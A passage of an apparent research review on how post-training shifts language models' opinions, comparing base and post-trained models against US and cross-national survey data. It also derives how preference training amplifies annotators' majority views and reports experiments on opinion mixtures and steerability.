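Post-trained models can also score near the centre because they decline to take a side. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) compared models' stances on politicians' social media posts under several prompts. Instruction tuning raised the share of neutral answers from 3.1% to 22.1% in a Gemma model, from 0% to 11.4% in a Llama model and from 5.1% to 16.2% in a Qwen model. With neutral and unsure answers excluded, consistency between prompts rose from 70.1% to 73.9% for Llama and from 63.0% to 70.3% for Qwen. With them included, Gemma's consistency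 fell from 60.8% to 49.5%, probably because it stayed neutral under some prompts and took sides under others. A single average would hide this behaviour too, so researchers need to count neutral answers separately.

### Three matched pairs on one survey

*Emulate or Estimate?* avoids several of these problems. It tests base and post-trained versions of Qwen3-14B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B (14B means 14 billion parameters). It uses 59 four-option questions on economic issues from a September 2019 Pew survey. The models had to represent seven populations: the general public, Democrats, Republicans, the very liberal, the very conservative, Protestants and people with high incomes.

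To test emulation, the researchers collected 100 free-text replies per question and population. They gave the base models the start of an interview transcript, ending where the participant was about to speak. For Democrats, the transcript began with the participant saying "I am a Democrat." They told the post-trained models to simulate a survey participant with a given trait or, for the general public, to reflect the full range of American opinion. To encourage variety, they set the post-trained models' temperature, which controls how random word choice is, to a high 1.5. Depending on the base model, 79% to 87% of replies were clear enough to match to one of Pew's options.

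To test estimation, they showed the models the options and asked what percentage of the population chose each one. The table gives the average errors over the seven populations. Total variation can be read as the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match, so it can't exceed 1. The Wasserstein distance can reach 3 on a four-option question.

| Model | Emulation: total variation | Emulation: Wasserstein | Estimation: total variation | Estimation: Wasserstein |
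|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 0.263 | 0.457 | 0.236 | 0.492 |
| Qwen3-14B, post-trained | 0.458 | 0.703 | 0.213 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.248 | 0.415 | 0.278 | 0.605 |
| Olmo 3 7B, post-trained | 0.372 | 0.573 | 0.285 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.274 | 0.443 | 0.223 | 0.460 |
| Olmo 3 32B, post-trained | 0.427 | 0.643 | 0.185 | 0.347 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | 0.142 | 0.267 |
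| Even split | 0.271 | 0.582 | 0.271 | 0.582 |

In all three pairs, the base model emulated all seven populations better than the post-trained model did, on both measures. On the alignment scale that Santurkar and colleagues use, the base models' Wasserstein errors correspond to scores of about 0.85 to 0.86, and the post-trained models' to 0.77 to 0.81. An even split across the answer options would score 0.81, and two of the three post-trained models scored lower. Base models also did better in OpinionQA, but here each one is compared with its own post-trained version, and the test uses no answer letters.

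Some of the gap may come from the prompts, however, because the base models continued an interview while the post-trained models followed an instruction to play a part. The base models also did better in a further test that used answer letters instead of free text, at every size of Qwen3 from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. That test also used a different prompt for each type of model.

The post-trained models mostly estimated opinion more accurately than their base versions. Olmo 3 32B's Wasserstein error fell by a quarter after post-training and Qwen's by about a seventh. The two versions of Olmo 3 7B tied on average, but post-training cut the error for the general public from 0.529 to 0.351 and raised it for the very conservative from 0.582 to 0.760. The larger models improved for both groups. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest error, but its base version isn't public, so nobody outside Anthropic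 can tell how much of that accuracy came from post-training.

### Too little and too much difference between groups

The study also tested how accurately the models reproduced differences between groups. For each of the 15 pairs among the six groups, it measured the gap between the two groups' answers, both in the human data and in the models' emulations. On average, the gaps were about 70% as large as the human ones in the base models' answers and about twice as large in the post-trained models' answers. At those averages, a real difference of 20 percentage points between Democrats and Republicans would become 14 points in a base model and 40 in its post-trained version.

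The base models were also better at identifying which groups differed most in their opinions. The rank correlation between the emulated and human differences was 0.61 to 0.75 for the base models and 0.35 to 0.59 for the post-trained ones (1 means that the pairs of groups come in the same order). This is some evidence against the objection that base models match the public only because their answers are spread out, since a model that answered at random wouldn't place Democrats closer to the very liberal than to the very conservative.

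The 70% figure is probably too high, though. Two batches of about 80 replies drawn from the same distribution would differ by roughly 0.1 in total variation by chance, which inflates the measured differences between groups. The base models' real compression may therefore be stronger. Chance is less likely to explain the correlations, which were all statistically significant for the base models.

### Why emulation and estimation favour different models

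A base model continues an interview transcript as some plausible speaker would. Each new run can produce a different kind of speaker, so 100 replies contain something like the range of people who might have been interviewed. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) made an early case for this view of GPT-3, arguing that the model contains many biases, each matching a particular part of the population, and that a suitable prompt can bring out any one of them.

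*Emulate or Estimate?* explains the change using the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, in which post-training concentrates the model on one character, the assistant. When asked to answer as a Protestant, the assistant plays much the same Protestant every time. The replies support this explanation. Pairs of replies from post-trained models shared 8 to 14 times as many two-word sequences as pairs from base models, even at the higher temperature. Randomness in word choice may change the phrasing of an answer without changing the opinion in it.

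Estimation needs only one good answer rather than this variety, because a question like "What share of Republicans think the economy is unfair?" has a factual answer. The base models already had some of the necessary knowledge, since most of their estimates were at least as accurate as assuming an even split. But a base model's estimates vary between attempts, whereas post-training teaches a model to treat the request as a question and answer it from what it knows.

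Post-training may also make a model worse at emulating some groups. Qwen3-14B's largest emulation error was 1.02, for very conservative people, about twice its base version's 0.50. This would fit the finding in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) that training a model towards one side of a disagreement also makes it worse at taking the other side on request.

The researchers acknowledge a simpler explanation, that post-training makes a model's answers less varied without creating any central character. This could also exaggerate group differences. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans favour a tax. If a model gives only each group's majority answer, the difference grows from 20 points to 100. But if 80% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans favour it, the difference falls to zero, whereas a model playing stereotypes might still oppose the tax when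 answering as a Republican. Questions on which both groups have the same majority could help to separate the two explanations, but the study reports group differences only as averages over all 59 questions.

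## Base and post-trained models against opinion in other countries

OpinionQA covers only one country, but people in most countries use the same few assistants. Durmus and colleagues therefore built GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions with the answers people gave in each country surveyed. Pew's Global Attitudes surveys supplied 2,203 of the questions, and the other 353 come from the World Values Survey, which has asked people around the world about religion, politics and morality since 1981.

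Durmus and colleagues tested one Anthropic model after RLHF and Constitutional AI, a method in which a written list of principles guides the training. They didn't test its base version. Although some of the principles encouraged the model to consider perspectives from outside the US, its default answers were most like those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Most of the human feedback used in training came from North Americans.

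On some questions, the model's answers were also far more one-sided than the public's in any country. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model put 1.35% of its probability on the economy. In the surveys, 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose the economy.

Telling the model to answer as someone from a given country moved its answers closer to those of people there, but sometimes too far. About 31% of Americans and a similar share of Russians consider sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. The model chose that answer 0.8% of the time by default and 73.9% of the time when answering as a Russian, citing traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity. As a Russian, it answered "morally acceptable" only 0.5% of the time, while 42% of Russians gave that answer.

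Durmus and colleagues also varied the amount of RLHF and were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled. The lean may therefore come from the pre-training text or from an earlier stage of post-training. Telling which requires comparing the model with base models.

### Seven countries before and after post-training

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) made that comparison with nine open models of about 7 billion parameters. Two were base models, Llama 2 and Mistral. Four were assistants built on them: Llama 2 Chat, Tülu 2 DPO, Starling and Zephyr. The other three were Tülu, Starling and Zephyr after supervised fine-tuning but before preference training (Meta never released that version of Llama 2 Chat). Human raters supplied the preferences for Llama 2 Chat, and GPT-4 supplied them for the other assistants.

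The researchers used the 245 GlobalOpinionQA questions that had answers from all seven countries: the US, China, Jordan, Brazil, Nigeria, Germany and Australia. They scored each model's similarity to opinion in each country with the Jensen-Shannon measure, then compared the other six scores with the American one. The table shows how much closer Llama 2 was to American opinion than to opinion in three of the countries, in percentage points. A negative figure means it was closer to opinion in the other country.

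| Compared with | Llama 2, base | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

The other models showed similar trends. Both base models agreed more with Nigerians than with Americans, and all the assistants agreed more with Americans. For Germany, Australia and Brazil, the gap with the US stayed about the same.

Ryan and colleagues repeated the test on two models from Chinese companies, Qwen and Yi. Yi's developer post-trained it almost entirely on Chinese-language data, yet Yi also moved away from Chinese, Jordanian and Nigerian opinion relative to American opinion. Qwen changed less. Post-training in a country's language evidently doesn't guarantee a move towards that country's opinions.

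All these figures are relative, so they could look the same whether a model moved towards Americans or moved away from everybody, but less from Americans. Sorensen and colleagues measured absolute distances to opinion in three countries on GlobalOpinionQA. Their results for three pairs of models are below (lower is closer).

| Model | US, base → post-trained | Japan, base → post-trained | Germany, base → post-trained |
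|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 → 0.56 | 0.47 → 0.57 | 0.46 → 0.57 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.37 → 0.53 | 0.40 → 0.55 | 0.39 → 0.55 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.36 → 0.52 | 0.33 → 0.51 | 0.35 → 0.51 |

Every post-trained model tested was further from all three publics, including the American public, than its base model was. The two studies used different questions, but together they suggest that post-training made these models' opinions less like those of people in general, and that similarity to Jordanians, Chinese and Nigerians fell more than similarity to Americans. Calling this "Americanisation" would be misleading, since the models didn't become more like Americans.

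The Nigerian reversal may also be weaker evidence about Nigeria than it seems. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that base models split their answers almost evenly, and such models will seem closest to whichever public is most divided. If Nigerians' answers to the 245 questions were more evenly spread than Americans', the base models could have matched them without absorbing any Nigerian opinions. The same doubt applies to the increased distance from Jordan and China, though greater decisiveness alone would not obviously make a model favour American answers.

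Ryan and colleagues examined whether Starling's reward model, which scored replies during its preference training, caused the tilt. They gave the reward model 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had it score answers naming each of 181 countries. Its ranking closely matched Americans' ranking in a 2017 Gallup poll, with a correlation of 0.93. But Starling itself still ranked the countries much as its base model did, probably because questions like these rarely came up in training. A slanted reward model is therefore not enough to explain the tilt.

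### How much disagreement each country keeps

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) compared the base version of Llama 3.1 70B with three successive checkpoints of Tülu 3, an assistant built on it, one from each stage of post-training. Each model read descriptions, about 60 words long, of real World Values Survey respondents in 12 countries, covering traits such as age, religion and trust in others, and predicted how each person had answered. There were six test questions and 10,000 predictions. Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the predictions by that of the real answers, so a ratio of 1 means that the predictions vary as much as the real answers.

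The study divides the countries into two groups. The Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) countries are Australia, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the US. The others are Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria.

| Stage | Correct predictions | Spread ratio, WEIRD | Spread ratio, other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.21 | 1.22 |
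| After supervised fine-tuning | 51.2% | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After preference training (DPO) | 49.7% | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | 50.6% | 0.83 | 0.45 |

Nearly all of the change happened during supervised fine-tuning, which also created a gap between the two groups of countries. Later stages barely changed that gap. This seems consistent with Durmus and colleagues' finding that more RLHF made little difference, although their model was trained differently.

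The models gave one best guess per person, and best guesses vary less than people do, so a ratio below 1 isn't a fault in itself. Ziaei calculates that an ideal guesser who knew only the descriptions would have a ratio of about 0.31. The base model's ratio of 1.2 is too high, and some of its variety must be error, since it guessed no more accurately than the others. It also received a differently worded prompt. These points don't explain why the same training cut the spread so much more for Kenyans and Indonesians than for Germans. Most of the other assistants in the study showed a similar gap, but the Qwen 3.5 9B models showed hardly any, so post-training doesn't always produce one.

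Post-training can also shift models in different directions. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compares open base models with their instruction-tuned versions on conflicts between a cultural norm and a person's own preference. Instruction tuning moved Llama considerably and Qwen slightly towards the preference, but moved DeepSeek and Mistral towards the norm.

### Where recent assistants stand

Most of the newer studies test only post-trained models, so they can show an assistant's default stance but not how much post-training contributed to it.

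*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) compared eight assistants' answers to 144 World Values Survey questions with public opinion in 66 countries and regions. Each model was asked to give a percentage for every answer option, and the results were scored with the alignment measure from OpinionQA, on which 1 is a perfect match. GPT-5 had the highest average, 0.862. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 with the US and 0.895 with Chile, but 0.788 with Myanmar and 0.786 with Egypt. The pattern was similar across models, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, was not especially close to China.

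Other studies also find that a developer's nationality is a poor guide to its model's opinions. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave eight assistants a survey by the psychologist Geert Hofstede that scores cultures on six dimensions, such as individualism and acceptance of hierarchy. Five of the assistants, including both DeepSeek models, were closest to the US out of the six countries considered. The DeepSeek models' scores differed from China's by an average of over 40 points per dimension, but from the US's by fewer than 20. On the cultural map that Nguyen and Ahmad used, all four models from Chinese developers were in the same half as the American ones.

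GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 are exceptions, coming out closest to Iran in Luther and Brown's test. That may mean little, because Hofstede's formulas put the midpoint of each dimension at 50, so a model that answered at random would resemble the country with the most middling scores. The researchers had also set the randomness of the models' word choice to its maximum.

Assistants' answers seem to match fairly recent opinion in each country. Liu and colleagues compared GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 with three waves of the survey and found the best match with the latest, though they tested this only on countries the models already matched well. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) asked four recent assistants, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to estimate answers in 40 countries. The models generally placed countries near their latest surveyed positions but lagged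 several years behind. Their estimates of change were worse. They understated how far countries had moved, showed movement where there had been little, and rarely reproduced a reversal, in which a society turns back towards its earlier values. A developer who wants to reflect current opinion in a fast-changing country would need newer surveys rather than the model's estimates.

### Naming a country

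If the default resembles American opinion, one remedy is to tell the model which country to consider. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested several ways of doing this on four post-trained models, using 101 questions from the World Values Survey and 13 combinations of language and country, such as Arabic in Egypt and Spanish in Mexico. Every prompt was in the local language. One made no other change, while the others also told the model that the user was from the country, told it to answer as a person from there, or told it to predict how such a person would answer.

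The table shows how much closer each prompt brought the answers to the local survey results, compared with a baseline of asking in English without naming a country. Distances are on a scale from 0 to 1, and the baseline distances were between 0.31 and 0.37. Negative figures mean the answers moved further away.

| Model | Language only | User's country | Answer as a person from there | Predict a person's answer |
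|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the four models and made no difference for Claude. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, post-trained models were also better at describing Americans than at role-playing them. The likely reason for both results is that a prediction has a factual answer.

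Even the best prompt removed only about a fifth of the distance to the survey. Part of the remaining distance was unavoidable, because each model gave a single answer per question, which can't match a divided public. But the models also changed their answers in the wrong directions. GPT-5.4's predictions differed from its default answers by 0.261 on average, but only 0.073 of that brought them closer to the survey. The gains were largest on religion, gender roles and work, where countries have well-known reputations, and smallest on democracy and trust in institutions.

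Telling a model to answer as people in one country can even leave its answers closer to opinion in another. When Luther and Brown told their eight models to answer as people in France, all eight ended up closer to US opinion than to French opinion, and their total distance from French opinion grew by 14%.

### Changing the language

The evidence is mixed on whether asking a model questions in a country's language brings its answers closer to opinion there. Durmus and colleagues found that asking in Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make their model's answers most similar to those of people who speak these languages. In Russian, the answers still resembled American and Canadian opinion more than Russian opinion. Wedgwood and colleagues found almost no benefit from changing the language alone. But Liu and colleagues report that switching to the local language improved the match in over 82%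 of 240 comparisons. Averaged over their eight models, asking in Chinese raised the match score with China from 0.812 to 0.837, and also naming the country raised it to 0.859.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Durmus and colleagues tested whether prompting in Russian made Russia the closest match, whereas Liu and colleagues tested whether the local language brought a model closer to local opinion than English did. A model's answers can move towards Russian opinion and still be closer to Canadian opinion. Liu and colleagues also used the survey's official translations and had the models state percentages, while Wedgwood and colleagues collected single answers, which can't show a small change in a distribution.

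Language also affects what a model writes when asked to be neutral. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 post-trained models write about 14 political topics in 16 languages. For each topic in each language, every model wrote ten passages in favour, ten against and ten that it was asked to keep neutral. The researchers converted the passages into numerical representations of their content and trained a simple classifier to tell the two sides apart. The classifier then placed the neutral passages on a scale between the two sides, and their average position is the model's neutral point.

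Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in the neutral point, mostly because its effect differed by topic, while the choice of model accounted for 12%. No language leaned the same way on every topic, so a developer couldn't correct for this with a single adjustment per language. The differences between languages also did not match known differences between cultures, so these results aren't evidence that a model asked in Arabic adopts Arab opinion.

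Systematic variation was only 12% of the total. The other 88% came from differences among passages on the same topic in the same language, mostly because the ten prompts were worded differently. All 11 models also received the same translated phrases, so an odd translation could shift all their results together. Still, a developer whose policy is to abstain can't assume that an assistant neutral in English will be neutral in Thai.

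### Why one default cannot match every country

A developer who wanted a single default to reflect world opinion would face large differences between countries. Ryan and colleagues report survey answers to a GlobalOpinionQA question on whether drinking alcohol is morally acceptable. In the US, 16% call it unacceptable and 47% say it isn't a moral issue, compared with 86% and 11% in Jordan.

No training method can get around that figure. Distances between distributions obey the triangle inequality, which means that going from the US to Jordan by way of the model can't be shorter than going directly:

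distance(model, US) + distance(model, Jordan) ≥ distance(US, Jordan)

The model's distances from Jordan and the US must therefore add up to at least 68%, so it must be at least 34% away from one of them. If its default were halfway between the two, about 51% of its answers would call drinking unacceptable, which is far from opinion in both countries. From there, the model could only get closer to Jordan by moving away from the US.

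Liu and colleagues use the average of all countries' answers as a benchmark because they consider it a plausible compromise. DeepSeek-R1 matched most countries less well than this average would have, and a few rich ones better. Assistants could therefore fit most countries better than they do, though they can't fit them all. The average isn't neutral, because counting every country equally gives Uruguay as much influence as China, while counting every person equally gives it almost none. Using a different default in each country avoids the compromise between countries, but still requires one between people within each country.

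### Matching a country and losing its minorities

Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that averaging answers within a country hides differences between groups. Suppose 80% of a country's people belong to a community where 30% support a law, and the other 20% belong to one where 90% do. National support is 42%. A model that says "yes" 42% of the time matches the national figure, but it is 12 percentage points away from the larger community and 48 from the smaller. A model that always gives the most common national answer says "no" every time and contradicts 90% of the smaller community.

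Training or scoring a model on how well it predicts individual citizens' answers favors a model that leaves out the minority view, even though that model is less representative of the country. Suppose 60% of a country's respondents agree with a statement and the model has no other information about them. A model that always answers "agree" is right 60% of the time. One that answers "agree" at random 60% of the time reproduces the country's split but is right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

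Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, found this effect when they fine-tuned six models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries. The models had already been post-trained, so this isn't a comparison with base models. Each model answered as people with a stated country, age, sex, education and other traits. Zhang and colleagues measured alignment as the similarity between a model's answer and the matching real person's, and diversity as the difference between the model's answers for people from different countries. Both scales run to 100, and real respondents score 37.9 on diversity.

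Fine-tuning raised alignment in all six models, by 1.7 to 11.9 points. Diversity, which had ranged from 17.5 to 31.2, fell below 11. In one version of Gemma 2 it fell to 0.5, so that model gave nearly the same answers for every country. The fine-tuned models also chose the most common human answer more often than people did. Alignment rose largely because the models relied on the majority answer, rather than because they had learned how the countries differ.

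Zhang and colleagues measured differences between countries, and Ziaei found the same trade-off within individual countries. Fine-tuning Tülu 3 on survey answers raised its correct predictions from 49.7% to 57.9%, the best result in the study, but lowered its overall spread ratio from 0.64 to 0.50. For Nigeria the ratio was 0.11, well below what an ideal guesser would produce. Always giving each country's most common answer would have scored 63.2% with no spread. Ziaei also trained a smaller model with a larger reward for answers more people had given, hoping to preserve the distribution. Its ratio fell to 0.21 because the most common answer always received the largest reward.

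One of the six questions asks whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10. The fine-tuned model answered 1 for all 1,544 people it simulated. Most people say "never", but the average answer in Kenya was 3.44, and answers there varied widely. GPT-4o, with no survey training, also answered 1 every time. Asking GPT-4o to state the distribution of answers, then drawing individual answers from it, restored the variety but reduced accuracy by 12 percentage points. Few developers would want an assistant to express the Kenyan range of views as its own, but a researcher or aid worker who wants to know what Kenyans think needs the assistant to report it.

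## How post-training moves opinions

Comparing released models can't show why post-training changes their opinions, because each model went through several kinds of training on data that its developer chose for many purposes. Researchers have therefore trained models on opinions mixed in known proportions. Part of the change also follows from the mathematics of preference training, which implies that a model can express an opinion almost every time even if only a modest majority of annotators preferred it.

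### From annotators' choices to the model's answers

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a reply that favours more immigration (A) to one that favours less (B). Developers usually fit the reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula, which converts the rewards r(A) and r(B) into the chance that A wins the comparison:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The best fit has exp(r(A) − r(B)) = 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so the reward gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. At this point the reward gap still depends on how divided the annotators were. A 90/10 majority would have produced a gap of ln 9, or about 2.2.

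The developer then trains the assistant to maximise this quantity:

average reward − (1/β) × KL(model, base model)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is the logarithm of the ratio of a reply's new probability to its old one, averaged over the model's replies, so it is zero for an unchanged model and grows as the model moves away from the base model. A larger β means a weaker pull towards the base model. Many papers multiply the KL term by β instead, so in those papers a larger β means a stronger pull. Training usually starts from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning, and that model's probabilities then replace the base model's.

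At the best solution, moving a little probability from one reply to another can't raise the total. This requires r(y) − (1/β) × log(new probability/base probability) to be the same for every reply y. Rearranging gives the solution:

new probability of y = base probability of y × exp(β × r(y)) / Z

Z is the sum of the numerators over all replies, so the probabilities add up to 1. With only two replies, training multiplies the base model's odds by exp(β × reward gap), which is 1.5 to the power β in the immigration example. DPO has the same target.

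The table shows the model's final share of replies favouring the annotators' majority view.

| Annotators' split | Base model's share for the majority view | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 50% | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 60/40 | 30% | 39% | 76% | 96% |
| 60/40 | 10% | 14% | 46% | 86% |
| 51/49 | 50% | 51% | 55% | 60% |

In the second row, 70% of the base model's replies oppose the annotators' majority view. With β at 5, training on the annotators' preferences makes most replies agree with that view, and the model ends up more one-sided than either the annotators or the base model. In the third row, the base model rarely expresses the majority view, and the same training doesn't quite bring it to half of the replies.

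At β = 1, the model matches the annotators' 60/40 split only if the base model is evenly divided. If the base model gives the annotators' majority opinion 30% of the time, β must be about 3.1 to match the split, and if it gives that opinion 10% of the time, about 6.4. A developer normally uses one β for all questions, so no setting will reproduce the annotators' opinions on every question.

### What the calculation assumes

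The example assumes that every reply takes one of two positions and is otherwise equally good. It also assumes that the reward model fits the annotators' choices exactly, that training reaches the best solution, and that the network can adjust its answer to each question independently. Real preference pairs usually differ in length, tone and accuracy as well, and developers often stop training early. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that stopping early can't entirely remove the bias, because training is heading toward a biased solution.

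With a 60/40 split, two randomly chosen annotators would disagree 48% of the time, more than the 37% and 23% that Xiao and colleagues cite from the training of earlier assistants. If every comparison had the same split, a disagreement rate of 37% would correspond to a split of roughly 75/25. The reward gap would then be about ln 3, and with a β of 5, an evenly divided base model would end up giving the majority answer 99.6% of the time.

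Researchers disagree about which part of the objective to blame. Xiao and colleagues blame the KL term, because it passes on the base model's bias even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead blames the maximising of average reward, and treats the KL term as a restraint that developers have to tune carefully. The two accounts describe the same formula with different weights on the KL term. When the weight is large, the model largely keeps the base model's opinions, and when it is small, the model gives only the answer with the highest reward. Without any KL term, even a 51/49 majority opinion would appear in every reply.

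### Training on known mixtures of opinion

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu and colleagues directly controlled the mixture of opinions in the training data. They took OpinionQA questions on which the majorities of two groups fell on opposite sides of the scale. They paired Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people with a high school education or less, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. For each pair they built 11 training corpora, in which one group's share of the answers rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. They trained on half of the questions, each reworded 25 times, and tested on the other half.

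Every model began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Some then had DPO, some had group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and some had both, in either order. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model answered each question eight times. A program drew a target from the two groups, in the same proportions as the corpus, and scored the answers against it. Training favoured the answers that scored above the average of the eight. All stages before the last used a balanced corpus.

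The researchers counted how often a model's most likely answer matched each group's majority answer. Amplification is how many percentage points more one-sided the model was than its corpus. The table shows the average amplification over three models and three pairs of groups, excluding the balanced and the wholly one-sided corpora. The highest possible average is 25 percentage points.

| Training path | Questions covered in training | Other questions |
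|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15 | −5 |
| SFT, DPO | +17 | −7 |
| SFT, GRPO | +9 | −8 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | +4 | −10 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | +13 | −9 |

On the covered questions, all five paths amplified the imbalance on average, as did 44 of the 45 combinations of path, model and pair of groups. On the other questions, the models generally shifted towards the group with more answers in the corpus, but by less than the corpus's imbalance. Amplification therefore seems to require training examples on the question itself or something very close to it.

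The figure for SFT can overstate amplification because the score counts only the model's most likely answer. SFT trains a model to match the proportions in its data, so a model that learned a 70/30 split perfectly would put 70% of its probability on the majority answer. That answer would be the most likely one on every question, and the model would get the highest possible amplification score despite matching its data exactly. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the full answer distributions. Amplification shrank on every path, most of all for SFT, but did not disappear.

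Even this second score can't fully distinguish copying from exaggeration, because it compares the model's answers with the groups' real answers, which are often close together. Suppose 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans favour a policy. A model that reproduces a corpus in which 70% of opinions favour the policy is more one-sided than either party, and it gets the highest possible score for agreeing with Democrats.

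The models' confidence is clearer evidence that DPO sharpens opinions. Confidence is measured from 0 (probability spread evenly over the options) to 1 (certainty). After SFT on a balanced corpus, it was below 0.25. On the three paths that included DPO, it ranged from about 0.7 to over 0.9, also on a balanced corpus. A model trained with DPO can therefore agree with each party equally often and still put nearly all its probability on one answer to each question.

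The formula does not readily explain the GRPO results. Liu and colleagues ran GRPO without a KL term, so the best solution would have been to give the majority answer every time, yet the two paths ending in GRPO amplified least. They attribute this to the fact that GRPO learns from differences among the eight answers, and a model that is already confident gives eight identical ones. If so, the low figure for the SFT, DPO and GRPO path may largely reflect models that were near balanced before GRPO and stayed there.

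When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, their agreement with a group rose roughly in proportion to the group's share of the corpus. They still learned a preference but no longer exaggerated it. For SFT and DPO, GPT-5.4 wrote the reasoning in the training examples to support whichever answer the researchers specified, so this result may not apply to a model that learned to reason another way.

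### Removing a preference

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a developer could undo a preference by training again. They took 11 Llama models whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0% to 99% and continued training them on each of the 11 mixtures.

A second round of SFT was the most predictable method. A final corpus with 40% to 60% Democratic answers restored equal agreement with the two parties, whatever the model's existing preference. With DPO, a balanced corpus changed the models' preferences only slightly, and offsetting the strongest preferences required a clear majority of examples from the opposing party.

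Training paths that combined DPO and GRPO were the hardest to correct. When training ran SFT, then DPO, then GRPO, no final mixture restored equal agreement for 4 of 11 Llama models, 5 of 11 Qwen models and 8 of 11 OLMo models. This path also showed the least amplification, which supports the idea that its last stage changed the models little in any direction.

Two models can give the same default answers but differ in how easily a prompt changes them, so a developer who checks only default answers would miss the difference. In one test of models trained in two stages, the prompt told the model to disregard its instructions and give the opposing party's answer. This flipped 58% of the relevant answers from models that were neutral after both stages, 14% from models that were Democratic after both, and 2% from models that were Republican after both. The rate was also 2% for models that moved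 from a Republican preference to a Democratic one, so the preference from the first stage seems to affect stability even after later training reverses it.

### Losing the other side

Dierking and colleagues studied whether a model trained towards one side can still take the other side when told to. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable actions that express opposite values. One question, for example, is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. The questions cover Hofstede's six cultural dimensions. They trained a separate copy of each model towards each end of each dimension, making 12 runs per model, and kept all questions about work and family out of training.

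The table gives Llama 3.1's average results on questions it had not seen in training. A question counts as steerable only if the model picks the matching action whichever side it is told to follow. Recognition means the model can identify which action expresses a described value, again for both sides.

| | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
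| Steerable | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |

(The 50% results from averaging runs trained towards opposite ends.) Default collapse was complete, and just as strong on questions about work and family. Steerability had already fallen to 27% after 48 training updates. By the end of training, the model gave the trained side's answer to almost every question, even when prompted to take the other side.

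A model might fail to follow such an instruction because it overrides the instruction or because it can't recognize which answer fits. Dierking and colleagues found mostly the second kind of failure, because steering rarely succeeded where recognition failed. When they trained the collapsed models further on recognition questions alone, steerability recovered to 95%, while the default mostly stayed on the trained side. The quick recovery suggests that SFT hadn't erased the model's knowledge of the other side but had made it hard to reach. It doesn't prove that lost recognition caused the lost steerability, since the two kinds of prompt have similar wording and practice on one may have helped with the other.

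The loss was much smaller when the models wrote their own answers. A judge model rated how well each answer followed an instruction, from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. When the models were told to take the side opposed to their training, the average fell from 6.28 to 5.12, so they could still argue for a position that they no longer chose from a list. A user would therefore notice a smaller loss in conversation than the 0.9% figure suggests.

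Survey questions also showed a smaller effect. The researchers trained models towards the majority answers of very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans on political questions from Pew. Steerability fell from 46% to 31%, and recognition training raised it to 66%. Steerability had less room to fall because the untrained model could recognise both sides on only 13% of these questions.

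A model can have a strong default and remain steerable. When Dierking and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO, default collapse was nearly complete at every β, but steerability stayed above 80% at a β of 0.5 and fell below 25% at a β of 20. A developer who wants a firm default can therefore use a low β and keep the other side accessible. For developers who don't want a collapsed default, the researchers propose stance-distribution matching, which keeps the model's mix of stances close to a chosen target.

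### When annotators disagree

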